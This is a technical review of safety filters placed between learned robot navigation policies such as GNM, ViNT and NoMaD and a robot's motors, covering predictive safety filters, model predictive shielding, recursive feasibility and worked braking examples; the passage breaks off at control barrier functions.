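# Safety filters around learned robot navigation policies: predictive control and safe corridors

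## Learned navigation policies and the need for a separate safety layer

Robot navigation is the problem of moving a machine, such as a warehouse cart or a four-legged inspection robot, from one place to another without hitting anything. The traditional solution is a chain of engineered programs. One builds a geometric map, another estimates the robot's position on it, and a third plans a path through the free space. *DevGRU* (Han, Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that maps and position estimates take a lot of work to build and maintain, especially in large buildings that change. A newer approach therefore replaces much of the chain with a learned navigation policy, a trained network that turns sensor data and a goal into motion commands, waypoints or a short path.

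Learned policies can navigate many buildings they were never trained in, but they still run into door frames and desks. Engineers can train the policy better, or they can leave it unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter is a second controller that passes safe commands and corrects or replaces unsafe ones. A predictive safety filter checks each command by planning the robot's motion a short way ahead. It can keep that motion inside a safe corridor, a chain of overlapping convex regions that contain no known obstacle.

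### What a policy takes in and puts out

Three openly released networks, GNM, ViNT and NoMaD, are the usual points of comparison, and all three steer by an ordinary colour camera. Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) trained GNM on about 60 hours of driving by six kinds of robot. The network takes the current camera image, the previous five images and a picture taken at the goal. It outputs five waypoints, each with a position relative to the robot and a change of heading, and an estimate of how many time steps away the goal is. When the goal is out of sight, the robot treats each of a series of stored pictures of the route as its goal in turn.

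ViNT has much the same inputs and outputs but a larger network, a transformer with 31 million parameters. Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) ran it four times a second, with a simple controller steering the robot towards the latest waypoints. NoMaD (Sridhar, Shah and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a sequence of future actions, so at a junction the same images can yield a left turn on one run and a right turn on the next. It also works without a goal picture, in which case the robot explores.

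Because robots differ in speed, training rescales every path, and the network's waypoints have to be converted back to metres on the actual robot. *VISTA* (Guerrier, Kobayashi et al., 2026) examines the usual conversion factor, which is the robot's top speed divided by the number of control cycles per second. At 0.4 m/s and 4 cycles per second, one unit of network output means 0.1 m. If the top speed is halved, the same output describes a path half as long, with turns half as wide, but the network gets no direct information about the change. In the paper's hallway test, driving more slowly, usually a precaution, made ViNT perform worse. It completed a sharp turn in all three runs at 0.4 m/s, but in none at 0.2 m/s or 0.1 m/s, where it hit something before the end of the turn.

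A safety layer treats a policy as a black box when it uses only the policy's outputs and not its inner workings, even if these are public, as ViNT's weights are. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested how well various signals predict a collision within the next three movements, using simulated agents that follow written directions. They measured the chance that a signal ranks a risky decision above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The policies' own scores, which might be expected to show when a network is unsure, reached only 0.30 to 0.67, and the direction of their relationship to risk changed from agent to agent. Clearance computed from a depth camera reached 0.76 to 0.83. A safety layer therefore does better using measurements of the surroundings than the policy's readable outputs, though the networks' hidden activity may contain more information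 than their scores do, which Pham and colleagues did not test.

### State, command, motion model, map

The worked examples all use the same robot, a disc of radius 0.3 m that moves in the plane at up to 1 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² along each axis, and it receives one command every 0.1 s.

The state is whatever a controller must know about the robot now in order to predict where it will be next. For the disc that means position p and velocity v, each with two components. The command is the acceleration a, which the robot holds for one cycle. The motion model gives the next state:

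p′ = p + 0.1 v + 0.005 a

v′ = v + 0.1 a

(The 0.005 is 0.1 squared, divided by 2.) Real robots usually have less convenient models. A wheeled robot that cannot slide sideways needs its heading in the state, and its commands are a forward speed and a turning rate. A policy such as ViNT outputs waypoints, which a tracking controller converts into an acceleration. This acceleration is the proposed command, meaning the policy's command for the current cycle before any correction.

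The obstacle map records which places are occupied, typically using data from a depth camera or laser scanner. The disc touches an obstacle when its centre comes within 0.3 m of the obstacle. GNM, ViNT and NoMaD have no such map. Their stored pictures show what the route looks like but don't give distances to the walls.

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the state in every cycle and searches for a sequence of future commands whose predicted motion minimizes an objective, commonly the distance to the goal plus a penalty for aggressive commands. The plan must satisfy the limits on speed and acceleration and, if the designer includes it, the 0.3 m minimum distance from everything on the map. The horizon is the number of future steps in the plan. The robot carries out only the first command. A tenth of a second later, the controller measures the state and plans again,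 so small errors in the model do not accumulate.

The horizon matters because a robot cannot stop instantly. Suppose the disc drives at 1 m/s straight towards a wide wall, along one axis. Full braking takes ten cycles and 0.5 m, so the centre must be at least 0.8 m from the wall when braking starts. If the centre is at 0.85 m and the robot coasts for one more cycle, it reaches 0.75 m, still well clear of the wall. But even full braking from there would bring the centre to 0.25 m, so the disc would hit the wall before stopping. A controller that looked only one step ahead would allow the coasting. An eleven-step plan, with one cycle of coasting and ten of braking, would show the collision while there is still room to stop.

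### How often the policies collide

The results in the original papers raise few concerns, partly because of the metrics used. GNM's success figures of 0.93 to 0.99 on four robots are average progress towards the goal, so a run that ends by hitting a desk just short of the goal would still score well. Sridhar and colleagues did count collisions for NoMaD, and reported 98% success in exploration with 0.2 collisions per experiment.

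Later tests by other groups look quite different. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five released models on two robots in five environments. They ran the models zero-shot, with no further training for those robots or environments. One robot, the four-legged Spot, has a built-in controller that prevents collisions, so the collision counts come from the other, a tracked vehicle with no such protection. The tracked vehicle drove a straight corridor of under 4 m towards a cardboard box, and a 28 m loop through a furnished office. A run ended at first contact.

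| Model | Corridor: runs with a collision | Office loop: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not run |

NaviBridger is a later relative of NoMaD, and CrossFormer is a transformer built to control many kinds of robot. On the office loop, 17 of 40 runs ended in a collision. The counts are too small to rank the models, because a policy that collides in half its runs still has a one-in-eight chance of avoiding a collision in three consecutive runs. The rankings also don't carry over from one building to another. ViNT, the best of the four on the office loop, collided in all five runs of a 36 m office and workshop course in the VISTA trials, mostly after heading for the wrong door. NoMaD also collided in all five, while VISTA, the new model being tested,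 completed all five.

*MonoMPC* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) reports the most lopsided figures. Its MPC planner works from a single colour camera. A trained model estimates how close each candidate command sequence would bring the robot to an obstacle, and the planner weighs that risk against progress. The paper compares this system with NoMaD on a wheeled robot among cardboard boxes indoors, over 60 experiments. The set-up made some allowances for NoMaD by placing the goal straight ahead, visible from the start, and giving the network extra training on data from similar rooms. NoMaD collided in 81.6% of runs and MonoMPC in 8.3%, and neither got stuck. The abstract claims a ninefold gain in success, but the table shows about a fivefold gain, from 18.4% to 91.7%. MonoMPC also drove more slowly, averaging 0.28 m/s against 0.46, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Because MonoMPC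 replaced NoMaD rather than correcting it, the comparison is good evidence that NoMaD hits things in clutter, but it does not show what a filter around NoMaD would achieve.

Newer policies are clearly better at reaching their goals than these ones from 2022 and 2023. In *WAM-Nav*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report 50.2% success at reaching a pictured goal in cluttered simulated scenes, against 16.3% for GNM, 12.6% for ViNT and 8.5% for NoMaD. Yet on a real humanoid robot, their policy still hit obstacles to the side and low obstacles that were barely in the camera's view, because the planned path left room for the camera but not for the body. An MPC controller tracked those paths, but accurate tracking does not help when the path itself is bad.

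Learned policies that reach their goal often hit obstacles on the way. Pham and colleagues tested six published instruction-following agents and found contact in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes, with the highest share for the agent that had the highest success rate. Contact here means that an obstacle cut a movement short; the simulator did not measure force. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) reports similar figures for vision-language-action policies, which map images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Only 40.6% to 57.8% of their successful runs were free of collisions, compared with 77.8% to 89.5% for policies that had a vision-language model choose among waypoints. Larger models did not consistently avoid more collisions.

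### Why a good average does not bound the worst case

Training can surely fix some of this. Han and colleagues blame data that consist mostly of collision-free driving, which teach a network little about getting out of trouble. They obtained a more robust policy by adding 10,000 samples from collisions. More training of this kind would no doubt bring further gains, but it lowers the rate of collisions without limiting what the policy may do next.

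Learned navigation policies need a separate safety layer partly because of how they are trained. GNM, ViNT and NoMaD learn by imitation, with training that minimises the average difference between the network's output and what the demonstrator did. A network that is exactly right in 99 decisions and a full metre off in the hundredth has an average error of only one centimetre. At four decisions a second, even one dangerous output in ten thousand occurs about every 42 minutes.

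That average also covers only situations the demonstrator got into. A small steering error takes the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next error may be larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some smooth, stable control problems, the error of any simple imitating policy, once it is driving, exceeds its error on the demonstrator's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The theorem does not show whether steering down an office corridor is one of these problems. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies two ways to reduce the growth: committing to several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations that stray from the ideal path. Committing to several actions makes the robot react later, which is a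 drawback around people.

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error against a score, so the designer can penalise collisions directly. The penalty discourages collisions but does not forbid them. Suppose the score gives one point for each second saved and subtracts 100 for a collision. A route that passes close to a table corner saves two seconds and hits the table once in a hundred passes. It gains two points and loses one on average, so training favours it. A penalty of 1,000 makes that route a net loss, but training would still favour a route that saves the same two seconds and hits the table once in a thousand passes. Sharma and colleagues likewise describe the safety guarantees of this approach as limited.

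Testing cannot easily show that a learned policy is safe either. It takes about 300 runs without a collision to be 95% confident that the collision rate is below 1%, and the result holds only under the test conditions. ViNT's three clean turns at 0.4 m/s were not reliable evidence of how it would perform at 0.2 m/s.

In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence about a robot's behaviour from mechanisms that constrain it. A collision rate, however low, is only evidence. Bounding the worst case requires a mechanism that checks every proposed command before it reaches the motors, using the motion model and the map instead of the policy's past performance. The mechanism is only as good as that model and map. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard map-based planner, the ROS navigation stack, on a map built from distances that a network had estimated from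 single camera images. With its speed capped at 0.5 m/s, the planner collided in 25% of runs and got stuck in another 51.6%.

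## Why one safety layer can cover any policy

A safety filter can work with policies nobody has examined because it checks the robot's motion, not how the policy chose the command. The example robot needs half a metre to stop from 1 m/s, whether the last command came from ViNT, a person with a joystick or a random number generator.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews filters built on quite different mathematics and describes them all with the same three parts. The monitor checks the proposed command. The fallback manoeuvre is a motion known to be safe, such as braking to a stop. The intervention rule determines what the motors receive when the check fails.

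The monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the robot and tests whether the fallback would still work from there. Testing only for contact in the next cycle is not enough, because a robot can be clear of a wall but already unable to stop before hitting it.

Suppose the disc drives at 0.8 m/s straight towards a wide wall, with its centre 0.75 m away. The disc touches the wall when its centre is 0.3 m away, and full braking now would stop the centre at 0.43 m. The policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². One cycle later, the centre would be 0.665 m from the wall and the speed would be 0.9 m/s. Stopping from there would take the centre to 0.26 m, so the disc would hit the wall and the command fails the check. Coasting for that cycle would pass, because full braking afterwards would still stop the centre at 0.35 m.

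The simplest intervention rule is a switch. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, simulates one cycle of the policy's command followed by the fallback. The real robot carries out the policy's command if the simulated robot comes safely to rest, and the fallback otherwise. The disc would brake fully for one cycle, and the policy would regain control as soon as one of its commands passed. Near the limit, this can make the robot alternate between accelerating and braking, so Gao and colleagues want explicit rules for returning control. A gentler rule applies the passing command nearest to the policy's, here an acceleration of about 0.55 m/s². Predictive safety filters find that command by optimisation.

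The monitor needs the robot's state, the obstacle map, the motion model with its limits, and the proposed command. The fallback needs the state and, if it involves steering, the map. The intervention rule needs only the proposed command, the monitor's result and the fallback. None of them uses the policy's weights, gradients or training data. For the disc, the policy supplies only two numbers per cycle, the acceleration along each axis.

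This saves a lot of work. Proving in advance that a network is safe means covering every state the robot might start from, and Bastani notes that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Those variables include the obstacles' positions if the proof is to hold in new buildings. A filter checks only the robot's current state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that engineers don't have to verify the filter again when they change the policy. A warehouse could replace ViNT with a newer network and keep its safety case, as long as the robot's body, brakes and sensors stayed the same.

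The policy can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did this without a model of an unconscious pilot.

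### The guarantee as an induction

The safety layer guarantees that the robot always has a stored fallback, which is a sequence of commands that would keep it clear of every obstacle from its present state and bring it to a stop in free space. The proof is by induction. The robot has a fallback in the first cycle, and if it has one in any cycle, it also has one in the next.

The robot starts at rest in free space, so its first stored fallback is to stay there. In each later cycle, the policy proposes a command, and the filter looks for a fallback from the state that command would lead to.

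- If the filter finds one, and the motion during the cycle itself is clear, the command passes. The new fallback replaces the old one.
- If the filter finds none, the robot carries out the first command of the stored fallback. The remaining commands are a valid fallback from the next state.

In both cases the next cycle also begins with a valid stored fallback, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. In the wall example, the fallback is eight cycles of full braking. When the filter rejects the acceleration, the robot brakes for one cycle, and the remaining seven still bring it to rest at 0.43 m. Once a fallback runs out, the robot is standing still in free space and can stay there indefinitely, so such states form a terminal safe set.

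Neither case depends on where the command came from or how it relates to earlier commands. The argument therefore holds for any sequence of commands, including random numbers, a network output stuck at full speed, and commands chosen to cause a crash by an adversary who has the filter's source code. A hostile command reaches the motors only if the robot would still have a fallback after executing it. The filter can treat a missing or malformed output as a failed check. Hsu and colleagues state their theorem for all possible task policies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) extends the approach to robots whose motion model is learned from data, and its proof relies only on the backup controller and an analysis of the model's uncertainty.

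The theorem covers only collisions. An adversarial or bad policy can still drive the robot in circles or hold it a centimetre from a wall for hours.

The theorem as Hsu and colleagues wrote it has a small gap. Their definition allows a monitor to be overcautious, so it might pass a command and then reject even the fallback one cycle later. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) states the missing assumption that a command that passes the check must lead to a state in which the fallback also passes. A filter that stores its fallback avoids the problem because it can follow the stored commands without having them approved again.

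Simulations support the argument when its assumptions hold. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, filtered a controller that was learning by trial and error to swing a pendulum upright. The pendulum had to reach 180 degrees without passing 185. With the filter, the controller succeeded after eight attempts and never broke the limits. Without it, the controller did break them. Borquez and Fisac trained a racing policy on tracks with gentle left-hand corners and tested it on tracks with much sharper ones, including right turns. The policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps on its own and in none with a filter. The filter used the simulator's own equations of motion, so the experiment tested the theorem with an exact model and doesn't show how well filters work on real cars. Filtered laps were also slower, taking about 30 seconds against 24 for the 15 unfiltered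 laps that finished, though those 15 may have been on an easier track.

### The premises

| Premise | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Correct state | The robot really does start at rest in free space, and every later prediction starts from its true position and velocity. |
| Correct map | A fallback that is clear on the map is clear in the building, and remains so while the filter stores it. |
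| Valid motion model | A passed command leads to the state from which the filter found a fallback, and that fallback then leads where the filter predicted. |
| Timely computation | Each cycle ends with either a new fallback or the decision to follow the old one. |
| Working actuators | The motors carry out what the filter sends, including full braking, and receive commands from nowhere else. |

Hsu and colleagues use a term from autonomous driving, "operational design domain", for the conditions under which such assumptions hold. Outside this domain, the filter still runs, but its guarantee no longer applies.

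They also acknowledge that assuming a perfectly known state is always a simplification. If the position estimate places the disc 0.1 m further from the wall than it is, a stop planned for 0.35 m would end at 0.25 m, so the disc hits the wall.

The robot does not need to have seen the whole building for the safety guarantee to hold. Hsu and colleagues prove the guarantee for a mobile robot in an unmapped but static environment. The filter treats all space as occupied unless the robot already knows it is free, and it accepts a command only if the robot could afterwards brake to a stop within that free space. The guarantee requires that perception never marks an occupied place as free and that free space stays free. It no longer holds if, for example, the depth camera misses a glass door or a person steps into the braking path.

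In the racing experiment, Borquez and Fisac made the filter's motion model wrong by lowering the tyres' friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6 without updating the filter. The policy then crashed in all 60 laps on its own and in 10 with a permissive filter. A more cautious filter setting still prevented every crash, but there was no proof that it would. Even with a perfect model, a filter can miss a slight collision if it checks positions only at the end of each cycle. At 1 m/s the disc moves 0.1 m between checks, so it can overlap a thin post by about 4 mm and be clear of it by the next check.

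The easiest premise to protect is that computation finishes in time. Bastani sets a time limit for the check and counts running out of time as a failure. The robot then follows a fallback it already has, so a slow processor can delay the robot without making it unsafe. This does not help if the state estimate arrives late, since at 1 m/s every tenth of a second of delay adds 0.1 m of position error.

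Actuator faults directly weaken the fallback. If the disc's brakes deliver half their rated deceleration, stopping from 1 m/s takes one metre instead of half a metre, and every stored plan is too short. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present filters as a way to increase confidence in a system, but still want some confidence in the primary controller.

### Wrapping a velocity, a path or a subgoal

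Engineers can attach a filter at several points between the policy and the motors. With ViNT, the filter can treat the five waypoints as a short path, or it can ignore them and correct the commands of the controller that tracks them. The proof holds at any of these points as long as the last check applies to what the motors receive. The choice mainly affects how much of the policy's plan the filter preserves when it intervenes.

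A velocity command gives the filter only the speed and turning rate for the current cycle. The filter can stay numerically close to that command, but it has no information about where the policy was heading. If a chair is in the way, the nearest safe command may steer left around it when the policy was about to turn right. The robot then views the room from a position the policy did not plan for, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

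When the policy outputs a short path, the filter has more information and can keep the route while changing the timing. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot arms. The system turns the policy's next several actions into a smooth trajectory. Up to a thousand times a second, it checks a short stretch of that trajectory followed by a stop along the same path. If the check fails, the arm carries out the most recent stop that passed. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) does the same for driving, keeping the planned steering and correcting only the acceleration.

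Römer and colleagues compared their method, which brakes the robot along its path, with a control barrier function filter, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set and can push it off its path. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs without a filter. Under the same rule against contact, it succeeded in 4% with the barrier filter and 69% with path braking. The path-braking set-up reached 70% with its safety check turned off, so the check itself lowered success by only about one percentage point. The rest of the drop presumably came from converting the actions into a trajectory.

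The result may not fully apply to navigation. Römer and colleagues left speed out of their policy's inputs so that slowing down would not produce unfamiliar inputs. GNM and ViNT take a series of recent images, which are more alike when the robot moves slowly, so braking changes their input. Braking along the path also works best when the obstacle moves away. If a box blocks the path, the robot stops in front of it until the policy outputs another route, and it deadlocks if the policy keeps outputting the same one.

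A subgoal is a nearby position for the robot to reach. If a policy outputs a subgoal, the filter can preserve only the destination, because the policy has not specified a route or a speed. Another controller has to choose both, and if the subgoal lies inside an obstacle, the destination has to change too.

### Collision penalties and planners that take hints

A collision penalty during training changes what the policy learns but doesn't check its commands when the robot drives. A stricter form of training caps the expected total of safety violations. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, class this as a relaxed form of safety because it limits an average. Penalties inside an online optimiser can be much stricter. Schoellig and colleagues note that, for convex problems, a large enough penalty gives the same solution as a hard constraint whenever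 the constraint can be satisfied.

Hsu and colleagues describe policies that are trained to account for the filter and trigger fewer interventions. The safety proof does not rely on that training, so a policy that learned to account for the filter poorly would move more slowly and jerkily but be just as safe.

Planners that use the policy's output as a hint are harder to distinguish from filters, because they also run on the robot and enforce collision constraints. In *Where to go next* (Brito, Everett and colleagues, 2021), a learned policy recommends a subgoal, and an MPC planner drives the robot towards it among other moving agents. The subgoal affects only the planner's objective. If the planner finds no solution that meets its collision constraints, the robot slows down.

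Brito and colleagues also ran the same planner with the final goal in place of the learned subgoal. Among ten agents of mixed behaviour, that version collided in 22% of 200 simulated runs, and the version with learned subgoals collided in none. The learned policy helped, but safety depended on it, because both versions had the same constraints and these did not prevent collisions when the planner was given a poor subgoal. If a safety filter's assumptions hold, replacing the policy can change how often the robot arrives but not whether it collides.

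*SaferPath* (Zhang, Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that only partly fits the definition of a filter. It takes a path from ViNT or NoMaD and stretches or shrinks it along two axes until it is clear of obstacles on a map estimated from the camera image. An MPC controller then tracks the result. The objective favours staying close to the policy's path, as a filter would, but it also rewards distance from obstacles, so the system can alter a path that was already acceptable. Stretching cannot bend a straight line, so a path that leads straight ahead into a box can only be shortened. If no stretching or shrinking clears the path, the robot stops and turns towards open space. The method stores no fallback and does not require the planned path to end at rest, so nothing guarantees that the robot will still have room to stop.

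## How a predictive filter checks and corrects a command

In every control cycle, a predictive safety filter searches for plans that end in a safe state, such as standing still in free space. It picks the one whose first command is closest to the policy's. The robot carries out that command and keeps the rest of the plan as its fallback.

### The optimisation problem

Wabersich and Zeilinger write this search as a single optimisation problem. Let x(0), x(1), …, x(N) be the planned states over a horizon of N steps, and u(0), …, u(N−1) the planned commands. In the simplest version, which assumes an exact motion model, the filter chooses the commands that

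minimise the distance between u(0) and the proposed command

subject to

- x(0) = the robot's measured state
- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) at every step
- u(i) lies in U at every step
- x(i) lies in X at every step
- x(N) lies in S

The starting condition makes the plan begin at the robot's current state. The function f is the motion model, so the plan contains only motion the robot can perform. For the example disc, f is the pair of formulas for the next position and velocity. U is the set of permitted commands, here accelerations of up to 1 m/s² along each axis. X is the set of permitted states, with a speed of at most 1 m/s and the disc's centre at least 0.3 m from every obstacle. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe X by linear inequalities, the same form a safe corridor uses to describe the free space around a robot. They also limit the plan to states and commands for which the motion model is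 known to be accurate.

S is the terminal safe set. For a robot that can stay stopped among static obstacles, the simplest valid choice of S is the set of all collision-free states with zero velocity, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes.

This one optimization problem replaces the separate monitor, fallback and intervention rule. If the proposed command leaves a safe continuation, the smallest distance is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the solution is the nearest command that leaves one. The objective does not include the plan's later commands, so the plan is not a forecast of where the robot will go. In an empty hall, every plan may show the disc braking to a halt while the actual disc keeps driving at full speed.

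The horizon has to be long enough for the robot to stop. The disc can slow by at most 0.1 m/s per cycle. A five-step horizon leaves four cycles for braking after the first command, so the filter would limit the disc to 0.4 m/s even with nothing around it. An eleven-step horizon allows the full 1 m/s. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, point out that a larger terminal set also makes a filter less restrictive, which helps when computing time limits the horizon.

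The motion model mostly determines how hard the problem is to solve. Schoellig and colleagues note that a linear model with linear constraints gives a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle reliably. The disc's model is linear, but a car with sliding tyres gives a nonconvex problem, in which a solver can get stuck at a poor solution or find none.

Keeping the filter's output as close as possible to each proposed command does not always work well. NoMaD may propose passing an obstacle on the left in one cycle and on the right in the next, and a filter that follows each new command could weave in front of the obstacle. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) describes a filter that chooses the safe trajectory that best matches the whole distribution of manoeuvres the policy proposes, so it needs more than one command per cycle from the policy. It measures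 the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.

### Why a safe plan always exists

Suppose the filter has found a plan and the robot has carried out u(0). If the model is exact, the robot is now in state x(1). To show that the next problem also has a solution, drop u(0), move the other commands forward by one place, and add a command κ that keeps the robot in S:

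u(1), u(2), …, u(N−1), κ

This shifted plan starts at x(1), where the robot is. Its states up to x(N) and its commands up to u(N−1) come from the old plan, so they already satisfy the constraints. Only the last step is new. It starts from x(N), which lies in S, and κ keeps the robot in S. For the disc, κ is zero acceleration, which keeps a stationary robot at rest. The shifted plan therefore meets every constraint. By the same argument, if the first problem has a solution, so does the problem in every later cycle, a property called recursive feasibility.

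The proof holds only if S is invariant, meaning that from every state in S some permitted command keeps the robot in S. The proposed command appears only in the objective, so it affects which safe plan the filter picks but not whether one exists.

Wabersich and Zeilinger assume slightly less. From any state in their terminal set S, a known controller must keep the system within its limits forever, but the system may leave S on the way. In their pendulum experiment, S contains states within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, at up to 30 degrees per second. A pendulum at the edge of S and moving outwards swings slightly past 30 degrees before it returns, and never comes near the limits of −60 and 185 degrees. Because the system can leave S, the shifted plan may end outside it, and the N-step problem can become unsolvable. Their algorithm then solves the problem again with N−1 steps, for which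 the old plan without its first command is always a solution. If the full problem stays unsolvable, the horizon shrinks by one in each cycle until the system is in S and the known controller takes over.

Some planners omit the terminal set. *HumanHalo* (2025) describes an MPC planner for moving among people that guarantees only that the next step is clear, provided the optimisation has a solution. The paper explicitly assumes recursive feasibility. The hard-constrained problem stayed solvable in all the nominal runs, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

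### The disc and the wall

Suppose the disc drives straight towards a wide wall at its full speed of 1 m/s, under a policy that always targets full speed. The policy's proposed command is therefore zero acceleration. Clearance here means the distance from the disc's edge to the wall.

The robot travels 0.1 m while carrying out that command and another 0.5 m under full braking, so the filter accepts the command whenever the clearance is at least 0.6 m.

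At 0.55 m it has to intervene. Let b be the deceleration during the current cycle. The disc covers 0.1 − 0.005b metres in that cycle and slows to 1 − 0.1b. Full braking from a speed v takes v²/2 metres. Everything has to fit into the clearance:

0.1 − 0.005b + (1 − 0.1b)²/2 ≤ 0.55

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

b² − 21b + 10 ≤ 0

The smallest b that satisfies this is (21 − √401)/2, or about 0.49 m/s². (The formula v²/2 lets the disc release its brakes the moment it stops. If it has to hold every command for a full tenth of a second, the answer is 0.50.)

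| Clearance | Speed | Policy asks for | Filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 m | 1.00 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 m | 1.00 m/s | 0 | −0.49 m/s² |
| 0.45 m | 0.95 m/s | +0.49 m/s² | −1.00 m/s² |
| 0.36 m | 0.85 m/s | +1.00 m/s² | −1.00 m/s² |

After the mild correction, the filter brakes fully until the disc reaches the wall. The objective counts only the change to the present command, so the filter uses up all the spare distance at once. After the cycle at 0.55 m, full braking is the only safe plan left. The disc comes to rest touching the wall, which is why practical designs add a margin. It stays there as long as the policy commands forward motion.

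Tearle and colleagues found that a filter working at the edge of its constraints can make the commands fluctuate rapidly. They added a penalty on changes between consecutive commands, small enough that staying close to the proposed command remains the priority. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add a constraint instead. They compute a value that grows with the planned motion's distance from a reference and require it to fall from cycle to cycle, so that the system settles. This suits tasks such as lane keeping, which have a reference to settle on.

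### When the solver fails or runs late

The proof guarantees that a safe plan exists, but the solver may not find one within a tenth of a second, so the filter has to store the last complete plan.

If the solver returns nothing when the disc has 0.45 m of clearance and is moving at 0.95 m/s, sending the policy's command would speed the disc up and lead to a collision. Repeating the previous command, a deceleration of 0.49 m/s², would also end in a collision, because one cycle later the disc would have 0.36 m of clearance and need 0.41 m to stop. The next command in the stored plan is full braking, which stops the disc in time. If the solver fails again, the disc carries out the command after that. An eleven-step plan contains ten commands after the first, enough to bring the disc to rest. It can then stand still until the solver recovers.

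When the full problem has no solution in a given cycle, Wabersich and Zeilinger solve it again with a shorter horizon. This helps less when the solver itself fails. But the rest of the stored plan already solves the shorter problem, so the robot can follow it without further computation.

The filter also has to discard a plan that arrives late, because the plan begins at a state the robot has already left. A solver that runs out of time may return a suboptimal plan as long as it satisfies every constraint, because the safety proof uses only the constraints. The robot then deviates from the policy more than necessary but is equally safe. An unfinished plan that violates a constraint must not replace the stored one, even if its first command is close to the policy's.

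With model errors the robot drifts away from its stored plan, and the constraints need tightening to leave room for that drift.

### Switching to a fixed fallback

Bastani's model predictive shielding switches between the policy's command and a fixed fallback, without any optimisation. Schoellig and colleagues describe it as a simulation-based variant of the predictive safety filter. Its computing time grows only linearly with the number of simulated steps, and it has no solver that could fail to converge.

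Switching to a fallback makes the robot's motion rougher than optimising the command does. At 0.55 m from the wall, a shield whose fallback is full braking sends −1 m/s², while the optimising filter sends −0.49. That leaves 0.05 m of spare distance, which is too little for the shield to accept the policy's next request. The disc brakes fully for eight cycles, down to 0.2 m/s. The shield then allows one cycle of acceleration, and the disc brakes for three more cycles until it reaches the wall. When several consecutive checks fail, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) keeps using the same fallback and computes a new one only when the old one stops working.

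A shield with a fixed fallback also accepts fewer safe states. If the fallback only brakes in a straight line, the shield rejects every state from which the robot would have to swerve around a post while braking, a manoeuvre that an optimiser can find. Bastani's experiment with a pole balanced on a moving cart shows how much the fallback matters. A network had learned to push the cart to the right in runs of 200 steps. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the pole exceeded its angle limit in nearly all the states visited. A shield kept the pole within the limit throughout. A shield with a poorer fallback, which could only steady a pole that was already almost upright and still, was just as safe but hardly let the cart move.

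A shield tests only whether the robot could safely abandon its task one cycle from now, so it can reject a command even when carrying on would be safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares shielding with gatekeeper, a method that simulates many possible times for switching to the backup and accepts the policy's command if any of them is safe. Gatekeeper stores the latest safe switching time and counts down to it between searches.

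The clearest example comparing shielding with gatekeeper is a simulated hallway where an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passes through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback is to hide in a side pocket. Shielding left the controller's command unchanged 55.3% of the time, but the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper left the command unchanged 87.5% of the time, and the robot let the obstacle pass once, then drove to the goal. Gatekeeper's longer search took 10.9 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 1.3 for shielding, but running the simulations in parallel removed the difference. These results are averages over five trials.

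It is unclear how far this applies to learned navigation policies. Plain shielding needs only the policy's current command, but gatekeeper simulates ten seconds of the policy's driving, so it also needs the commands the policy would give in places the robot has not reached. The controller in the hallway test computes its commands from position and velocity, so they are easy to predict. ViNT computes its commands from camera images, which a filter does not have for future positions. ViNT's five waypoints could serve as a forecast, but only for a short stretch.

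### One-step filters with control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) filter does not plan a manoeuvre in each cycle. The designer supplies in advance a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then limits how fast h may fall. In continuous time the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

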